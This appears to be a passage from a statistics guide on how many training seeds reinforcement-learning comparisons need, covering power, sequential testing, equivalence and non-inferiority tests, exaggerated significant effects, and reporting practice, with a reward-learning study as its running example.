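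Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 seeds per group to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the standard calculation gives 64. Their figure is probably higher because they simulated no sizes between 50 seeds, which gave 69% power, and 100, which gave 94%.

A comparison needs fewer seeds when the paired differences vary less from seed to seed. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), agents with and without a memory of earlier observations learned to pick up a ball in a small grid world, and both kinds ran on the same 30 seeds. Detecting a difference in final success with 80% power would take an estimated 43 seeds for a difference of 5 points, 11 for 10 points and 3 for 20 points. These figures imply that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 12 points, little more than a third of the median standard deviation in the running example.

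The estimate of three seeds is too low because Reveron-Fonseca used the formula without the small-sample adjustment. With three seeds, power would be about 38%, and reaching 80% would take five seeds. The adjustment barely changes the estimate for 5 points.

The same study shows that a poor choice of outcome can increase the number of seeds needed. Reveron-Fonseca also scored each run as pass or fail on whether the agent had acquired the task, based on its success rate at two consecutive checkpoints. Detecting a 10-point difference in the pass rate would take 93 seeds instead of 11, mainly because replaying the same checkpoints often changed the result.

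Results can vary even less between runs in language-model training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, estimates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. These estimates assume separate seeds for each method and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs of one method, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. In the running example, the standard deviation of the difference is 32 points, so the seed counts would be about 20 times as large, and detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 330 matched seeds.

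A caption in the same chapter nevertheless calls a 5-point gain "already defensible at three" seeds. With the assumed spread, 5 points is one standard deviation. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, a t-test with three seeds per group detected a difference of that size only 16% of the time.

### Spending a fixed budget

Few groups can run more of everything, but they can change how they divide their runs. The main comparison by Katkuri and colleagues took 135 training runs. The table shows four ways to divide about that many runs. The last column uses an assumed standard deviation of 32 points for the paired differences in every comparison and applies the first Holm threshold to the planned comparisons between PL and BT-Kwise.

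| Design | Seeds | Tests | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods, three tasks | 5 | 9 | 99 points |
| One ranking size, five methods, three tasks | 9 | 3 | 43 points |
| PL and BT-Kwise only, one ranking size, three tasks | 22 | 3 | 24 points |
| PL and BT-Kwise only, one ranking size, one task | 67 | 1 | 11 points |

Using a single ranking size more than halves the smallest detectable difference, because it frees runs for extra seeds and reduces the number of tests, but the study can then no longer show how ranking size matters. Dropping the baselines as well nearly halves the detectable difference again, but readers then cannot tell whether either method improves on simple pairwise labels. A compromise is to run fewer seeds for the baselines and the oracle than for the two methods in the main comparison, since rough estimates are enough to show whether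 the task leaves room for improvement.

Cutting the number of tasks increases power the most, but it also narrows the conclusion the most. Running 67 seeds on Drawer Open would provide no evidence about button tasks. If researchers want to claim a win on every task, they don't need to correct the tests, but every test must be significant. With three independent tests at 80% power each, the chance of that is only 51%. Raising it to 80% requires about 93% power per test, which increases the number of seeds needed to detect a 20-point difference from 23 to 33.

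If only the overall difference matters, a researcher can keep all nine tasks without new runs by averaging PL's nine differences from BT-Kwise within each seed. This leaves five numbers and one test. In the published scores, these averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, so five seeds give 80% power to detect an overall difference of about 26 points. The average hides cases where PL wins on one task and loses on another, so it suits a question about the typical effect of the fitting rule.

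Reducing the variation between seeds can also reduce the number of seeds needed. Verma reports that training with weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of ordinary 16-bit training, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. A ratio like this is uncertain when estimated from few runs. With five runs per setup, two equally variable setups would show a threefold difference in standard deviation about 6% of the time.

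Choosing a setup with less variation between seeds may also change what the comparison can show. When Katkuri and colleagues picked images from different stages of Drawer Open, the standard deviation over three seeds fell from 34 to 12 points. But average success also rose to 93%, which leaves little room for one fitting rule to beat another.

### Adding seeds after looking at the results

Adding seeds until the result is significant can produce a finding that one more seed would overturn. On Button Press at K = 5, a researcher who tested after every seed, starting with the second, would have seen p-values of 0.30, 0.17, 0.10 and then 0.045, and could have stopped there. If a sixth seed had shown no difference between the methods, the p-value would have risen to 0.052. Katkuri and colleagues ran five seeds in every comparison, so there is no sign that they chose the number this way.

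Researchers who add seeds until the p-value falls below 0.05 retest nonsignificant results but not significant ones. When the methods are equally good, each extra test is another chance of a false positive. With normally distributed differences, testing halfway through and again at the end raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. Five evenly spaced tests raise it to about 14%, and ten to about 19%. If researchers could keep adding seeds and testing indefinitely, the rate would approach 100%.

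Researchers can still look at the results early if they fix the number of looks and the thresholds in advance. The simplest valid rule divides the 5% false-positive rate between the looks, much as Bonferroni's correction divides it between tests. For example, a study could test after 10 seeds at a threshold of 0.01 and, if the result is not significant, test again after 23 seeds at 0.04.

Early looks can save many runs. With a spread of 32 points and a true difference of 40, this plan would stop after 10 seeds about 73% of the time. If the true difference is 20 points, the plan usually runs to the end, and its power is at least 78%, close to that of a single test on 23 seeds. However, studies that stop early tend to overestimate the difference, because a lucky start makes stopping more likely.

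*AdaStop* (2023) applies this idea to several agents at once. It evaluates the agents in batches and compares a test statistic with a new boundary after each batch. It computes each boundary from random permutations of the scores, so it does not assume normal distributions, and it adjusts for the number of comparisons and the earlier looks at the data. About 10,000 permutations are usually enough. AdaStop suits a study with many methods, because researchers can settle clear differences early and use the remaining runs for the close comparisons. It permutes scores between agents, so it fits separate seeds better than matched ones. For matched seeds, a similar procedure would flip the signs of the paired differences.

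Researchers can also stop early because a method looks hopeless. If they then claim no difference, this cannot create a false positive, but it does lower the power. Alternatively, they can use the first ten seeds to update the estimate of $\sigma_d$ and recalculate $n$, without testing the mean difference. This affects the false positive rate far less than repeated testing does, and it avoids relying on a pilot that may have underestimated the spread.

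## Stating what the result shows

Katkuri and colleagues write in their abstract that PL can train policies "as effectively as" BT-Kwise and the two pairwise baselines. Their evidence on BT-Kwise is nine tests that found no significant difference after correction. With five seeds, that is almost no evidence that the methods are equally good. To support the abstract's wording, the data would have to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

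### Testing for "equally good"

For each comparison, the table gives the mean difference in success rate (PL minus BT-Kwise) with its 95% confidence interval. All figures are in percentage points and come from the published scores.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Smallest margin for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open, K = 3 | −9 | −38 to 20 | 31 |
| Drawer Open, K = 4 | 2 | −34 to 38 | 29 |
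| Drawer Open, K = 5 | −8 | −48 to 32 | 39 |
| Door Close, K = 3 | −4 | −54 to 46 | 42 |
| Door Close, K = 4 | −4 | −55 to 47 | 43 |
| Door Close, K = 5 | 7 | −78 to 92 | 72 |
| Button Press, K = 3 | −14 | −47 to 19 | 40 |
| Button Press, K = 4 | −4 | −57 to 49 | 45 |
| Button Press, K = 5 | 19 | 0.7 to 37 | 33 |

The median interval extends 40 points on either side of the estimate. Several of these intervals include a difference of 40 points, which would make one method plainly less effective than the other.

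An equivalence test checks the claim directly. Before seeing the scores, researchers choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference they would still call unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\Delta$ in one direction or the other. The usual procedure runs two one-sided t-tests, with the statistics

$$t_L = \frac{\bar D + \Delta}{s_D/\sqrt n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_U = \frac{\bar D - \Delta}{s_D/\sqrt n}.$$

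The first one-sided test checks whether the true difference is above $-\Delta$, and the second checks whether it is below $\Delta$. If both are significant at 0.05, the researchers can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

The last column of the table gives the smallest margin at which each comparison would have passed. Even the smallest of these, 29 points for Drawer Open with K = 4, would allow success rates of 50% and 78% to count as equivalent. Researchers who picked the margin from this column could declare any two methods equivalent, so they have to fix it in advance.

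"As effectively as" allows for PL being better, so a one-sided test fits the claim better. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new method could be worse by more than the margin $\Delta$. By convention, the new method passes if the lower end of the 95% interval is above $-\Delta$. With a margin of 10 points, PL would pass on Button Press with K = 5 and fail the other eight comparisons.

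The claim has slightly more support against the pairwise baselines if PL uses its best ranking size on each task. On Drawer Open, PL with K = 4 averaged 3 points lower than BT-Pairwise, with an interval from −12 to 6. That is close to passing, although choosing K after seeing the results favours PL. On the other two tasks, the lower ends of the intervals against BT-Pairwise are −47 and −38.

Katkuri and colleagues also describe PL with one ranking per round as "competitive" on individual seeds, because it matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five. It was 100, 35 and 85 points behind on the other three. The interval for the mean difference runs from −100, the worst possible value, to 17.

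If the two methods were truly equal and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 32 points, showing non-inferiority within 10 points with 80% power would take about 83 seeds, and showing equivalence within the same margin would take about 90. Showing that one method is as good as another therefore takes at least as many seeds as detecting a 10-point advantage.

The non-inferiority margin should reflect what users gain in return for a possible loss. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, report that their method matches a standard memory of past experience with 10 to 50 times less storage. Someone short of storage might accept a slightly lower score, so non-inferiority is the natural test. PL makes fewer VLM calls than RL-VLM-F, which could justify a margin of several points. It saves no calls over BT-Kwise, so there is little reason to accept any loss in that comparison.

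A non-inferiority result also means little on a task that is too easy or too hard, because the difference between two methods is exactly zero when both always succeed or both always fail. Researchers can include an oracle and a deliberately weak method to show that the task separates good methods from bad ones.

### A non-inferiority study with five seeds

Five seeds can be enough when results vary little. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained image generators that score their own pictures. These self-scores become unreliable during training, so the method also sends a small share of the pictures to outside scoring models. Chen and Pan wanted to know whether this works nearly as well as having a separate model judge every picture.

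They ran each method on five seeds and calculated paired differences on the benchmarks GenEval and DPG-Bench. A method counted as non-inferior only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its paired difference was above the negative margin on both benchmarks. The table shows the GenEval results for one generator, Scale-RAE, where the margin was 5.55 points. The DPG-Bench results led to the same decisions.

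| Method and share of pictures scored externally | Difference from judging every picture | 95% interval | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of pictures, 1/32 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 4.0 | Yes |
| Adaptive choice of pictures, 1/64 | −2.5 | −4.3 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fixed schedule, 1/64 | −5.9 | −8.1 to −3.7 | No |

The paired differences behind these intervals have standard deviations of about 2 points or less. The median standard deviation in the running example is 32 points, so the same number of seeds that gives a useful answer here gives almost none in that example.

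With 1/64 of the pictures scored, the adaptive method is both significantly worse than the full judge and non-inferior to it, because the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero but stays within the non-inferiority margin. A paper that reported only "non-inferior" would not tell readers that the method probably performs worse.

The margin is open to question. Chen and Pan followed a convention from drug trials and set it at half the full judge's advantage over training on self-scores alone, with a minimum based on measurement noise. They fixed this rule before comparing the new methods with the full judge. But training on self-scores alone made the generators worse than before training, so part of the judge's advantage is avoiding that damage. On DPG-Bench, the second generator, Show-o2, scored 85.0 before training, but a score as low as 84.0 would count as non-inferior, so a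 method could in principle make the generator worse and still pass.

The main finding still holds, because the adaptive method with 1/32 of the pictures also passed on both generators when Chen and Pan tried a much stricter margin based only on measurement noise. The result with 1/64 is more fragile and fails if the margin falls below about 40% of the full judge's advantage. A margin stated as a number of points, with a reason, would have been easier to assess.

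### Significant differences are often too large

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) uses "type M (magnitude) error" for the exaggerated effect sizes that low power causes in significant results, and "type S (sign) error" for a significant result in the wrong direction.

The running example, with five seeds and a standard deviation of 32 points, illustrates both errors. If PL's true advantage were 20 points, studies like this one that reached p < 0.05 would report an average difference of about 35 points. If the true advantage were 10 points, the significant differences would average about 30 points in size, three times the truth, and about one in 15 would wrongly favour BT-Kwise. With 23 seeds and a true advantage of 20 points, the average significant estimate would be about 22 points, so a well-powered study exaggerates the difference much less.

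Gelman and Carlin advise basing such calculations on outside evidence about the likely size of the effect, not on the observed difference. In the running example, the other eight comparisons give a rough idea of the likely effect. BT-Kwise leads by an average of 4 points across them, so a true 19-point advantage for PL on Button Press would be surprising.

This comparison also has the smallest spread of the nine, a standard deviation of 15 points against a median of 32. The t-statistic divides by the estimated spread, so the comparison with the smallest p-value tends to be one whose spread came out too low by chance. Assuming the true spread on Button Press is the same for all three ranking sizes, pooling their variances gives 19 ± 30 points and a p-value of about 0.19.

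Pooling may overstate the spread at K = 5, because BT-Kwise almost never succeeded there and scores near zero cannot vary much. Five seeds are too few to tell whether the spread is really smaller, but the p-value of 0.045 depends on the small observed spread as much as on the 19-point difference.

In their results section, Katkuri and colleagues give both the original p-value and the corrected one, 0.405. In their conclusions, they mention only a "nominally significant improvement", and many readers will not know that "nominally" means "before correction". They also write that the comparison "provides evidence" that keeping the full ranking can help. Saying that the result makes the comparison worth repeating would be closer to what they found.

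### Claims about all the tasks together

A reader may care more about which method is better overall than about Button Press. Counting wins answers this poorly because a 2-point win counts as much as a 19-point win. Averaging the nine differences within each seed allows a single test of the overall difference.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL minus BT-Kwise, average of nine | 12.2 | −12.2 | −18.9 | −6.1 | 16.7 | −1.7 |

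The 95% interval runs from about −21 to 18 points. It is for the average difference that new seeds would give on these three tasks, with each task and ranking size weighted equally. We see little sign that opposite effects in different settings cancel out in this average, because the nine differences have a standard deviation of about 10 points, less than the roughly 17 we would expect from their standard errors alone.

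Averaging within seeds first is cautious, because it allows for any correlation between runs that share a seed number. But seed 0 on Drawer Open and seed 0 on Door Close are separate training runs on different tasks, so their random variation is probably unrelated. Estimating the spread within each task and then combining the three estimates uses this independence, and narrows the interval to about −14 to 10. This interval still includes differences that users would care about.

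#### Tasks as the unit of analysis

Neither interval applies to tasks outside the study. To generalize to other tasks, a study has to sample its tasks from a larger group and treat each task as one observation. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They showed a language model its own earlier attempts at a task, each with a reward beside it, and tested whether the model's improvement depended on the rewards being true. They drew 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks, ran three seeds per condition, averaged the results across seeds within each task and ran a paired t-test on each benchmark's 40 differences.

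Kwon and colleagues reject pairing by seed because averaging over tasks first hides how much the tasks differ, which they say makes the intervals misleadingly narrow. Their reason is good for claims about the benchmark as a whole, which they can make because they sampled their tasks at random. For a claim about the same 40 tasks with new seeds, the variation between tasks is irrelevant and pairing by seed is valid, though three seeds are very few.

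The running example shows that pairing by task can mislead too. PL's average differences from BT-Kwise on the three tasks are −5.0, −0.3 and 0.3 points, which give a 95% interval of −9 to 6. This looks more precise than either seed-based interval, but it rests on only three numbers that happen to be close together. Their standard deviation is 3 points, whereas chance variation between seeds should typically produce one of about 9. The three tasks also aren't a random sample of Meta-World.

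Kwon and colleagues report six main intervals, all of which include zero. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, true rewards beat no rewards by 3.7 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 13.0. They fairly describe the conditions as "indistinguishable" and add that this does not prove a zero effect. They also argue that the intervals limit the effect to a small fraction of the model's total improvement. This is an equivalence claim, but they did not fix a margin in advance, and 13 points on a programming test is not obviously small.

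#### Counting wins over tasks and seeds

A sign test counts how often each method wins across all combinations of task and seed, ignoring ties. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each method were equally likely to win. The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a particular distribution. In the running example, PL wins 20 of the 45 pairs of runs, BT-Kwise wins 20 and five are tied, so the p-value is 1.

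This test can mislead because it treats every pair as independent evidence. Suppose a study covers 12 games with five seeds each, and the new method wins on every seed in eight games and loses on every seed in the other four. It wins 40 of the 60 pairs, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, and 8 of the 12 games, which gives a p-value of 0.39. If the claim is that the method will do better on most games of this kind, only the calculation over games is right, because more seeds on the same games provide no evidence about other games.

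#### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) for summarising results across many tasks. It is the mean of the middle half of the scores, after pooling the runs from all tasks. The IQM is a compromise between the mean, which a few enormous scores can dominate on Atari games, and the median, which hardly changes if a method fails completely on nearly half the games.

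A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the runs separately within each task and recalculating the interquartile mean (IQM) thousands of times. The set of tasks stays fixed, so the resulting interval describes the variation expected from new runs on the same tasks.

Pooling all three ranking sizes, the IQMs are 53.9% for PL and 56.1% for BT-Kwise. The difference of 2.2 points is close to the 1.7-point difference between the ordinary means. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so trimming is not needed to limit the effect of enormous scores, and it can hide differences between methods when runs tend to succeed or fail completely. A method that learns a task perfectly on 20% of seeds and otherwise fails has an IQM of zero, the same as a method that never learns it. Trimming also affects tasks unevenly. None of PL's 11 lowest scores came from Drawer Open, and only one of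 its 11 highest came from Button Press. For a few tasks scored by success rate, the ordinary mean is easier to interpret.

Adding tasks reduces the bootstrap's problems with small samples but doesn't remove them. With five seeds per task, resampling understates the standard error of a mean by about 11%, however many tasks there are. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true mean about 92% of the time. With ten seeds, coverage rises to about 94%, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that their intervals work well from about ten runs per game.

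### The dispute over significance tests

Agarwal and colleagues also advise against significance tests. They argue that a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no, and that readers often misinterpret p-values as the probability that a finding is false or as a measure of its importance. They prefer estimates with intervals. The running example gives them some support, because a different outcome in a single evaluation episode could have moved the Button Press result across the 0.05 threshold.

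The main objection to intervals is that they do not remove the yes-or-no decision, because many readers will first check whether the interval contains zero. Nine unadjusted intervals also carry the same risk of a false alarm as nine unadjusted tests, but papers rarely correct intervals. Bonferroni's correction for nine comparisons widens the Button Press interval from [0.7, 37] to [−17, 55].

Colas and colleagues defend tests because someone has to decide whether an improvement is real enough to build on, and a test limits how often that decision is wrong. This argument is convincing when the researchers have planned one comparison and chosen enough seeds for it. For a small exploratory study, the estimate and interval are more useful than the test result. A paper can report both, as long as it does not call a difference "significant" instead of giving its size.

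*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) illustrates how much the wording of a significance claim matters. Its method, PBRR, starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. The paper compares PBRR with five other methods in four environments, with learning curves averaged over three seeds. It reports that in every environment except a traffic simulation, PBRR beats every baseline "with statistical significance in at least one iteration".

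An iteration is one round of collecting preferences and retraining, so each run offers several chances to find a significant difference. The phrase also does not specify whether PBRR beat all five baselines in the same iteration or each in a different one. A claim about the final iteration, or the average over all iterations, would have needed only one test per baseline. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that no baseline outperforms PBRR after the first iteration. If this means that no baseline was significantly better, it is weak evidence, because with so few seeds a baseline's lead would have to be large and consistent to be significant.

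Their graphs use a helpful scale, on which 0 is the performance of a supplied reference policy and 1 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. However, the researchers count any seed's score below −1 as −1 before averaging. This makes very bad runs look less bad, which probably understates PBRR's lead, but it also shrinks the error bars. An appendix gives the original returns, so readers can check the effect.

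### A results paragraph for the example

To be accurate, the abstract in the running example could replace the claim that uses "as effectively as" with this sentence: "With five seeds, the average difference between PL and BT-Kwise was small, but either method could still be better by up to about 20 points."

PL and BT-Kwise each ran on training seeds 0 to 4 for every task and ranking size. A seed's score is the percentage of 20 evaluation episodes in which the final policy met Meta-World's success criterion. Averaged over three tasks and three ranking sizes, PL's success rate was 1.7 points lower than BT-Kwise's (95% interval −21 to 18, from five seed averages). This interval is too wide to show that either method is better or that the two are equally good. The largest difference was on Button Press with K = 5, where PL averaged 26% and BT-Kwise 7% (difference 19 points, unadjusted 95% interval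 0.7 to 37). PL scored higher on all five seeds, but Holm correction for nine comparisons raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.405, so the difference needs to be repeated on new seeds before it can support a claim that PL is better. The intervals for the other eight comparisons all include zero and extend between 29 and 85 points on either side of the estimate. The results apply to these three tasks, the SAC algorithm and 100,000 training steps.

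The paragraph gives the overall result first, although the Button Press result is more striking. It also states the limits next to the numbers, so that readers who skip the discussion still see them.

### What to publish

Katkuri and colleagues already publish more than many studies do, including every seed's final score, the prompts and a long table of settings. A complete record of a small matched-seed comparison would contain the following.

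- **Scores:** the score of every seed, method and task at every evaluated checkpoint, with the outcome of each episode. Readers can then estimate the episode noise and try another checkpoint rule.
- **Seeds:** the training seeds, the starting positions used for evaluation, and what each seed controls. The record should also list runs that crashed, and any that the researchers repeated or left out.
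- **Definition of success:** the exact criterion, and whether an episode has to meet it at any step or at the last one.
- **Analysis plan:** the main comparison, the test, the family of tests, any equivalence margin and the reason for the number of seeds, with a date that shows when the researchers fixed them.
- **Results of each comparison:** the paired differences, their mean and interval, and the p-value before and after correction.
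- **Search effort:** the number of settings, tasks and camera positions tried for each method, including those that failed.
- **Labels:** the VLM's exact version, the images it received and its replies. A hosted model can change or disappear, and nobody could then collect the same labels again.
- **Code and trained models:** the program, the policies and the finished reward models. Other researchers can then train new policies on the rewards, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with theirs. They found that one repaired reward, for giving insulin to simulated patients, worked well at the original training length but led to worse policies when training went on much longer.
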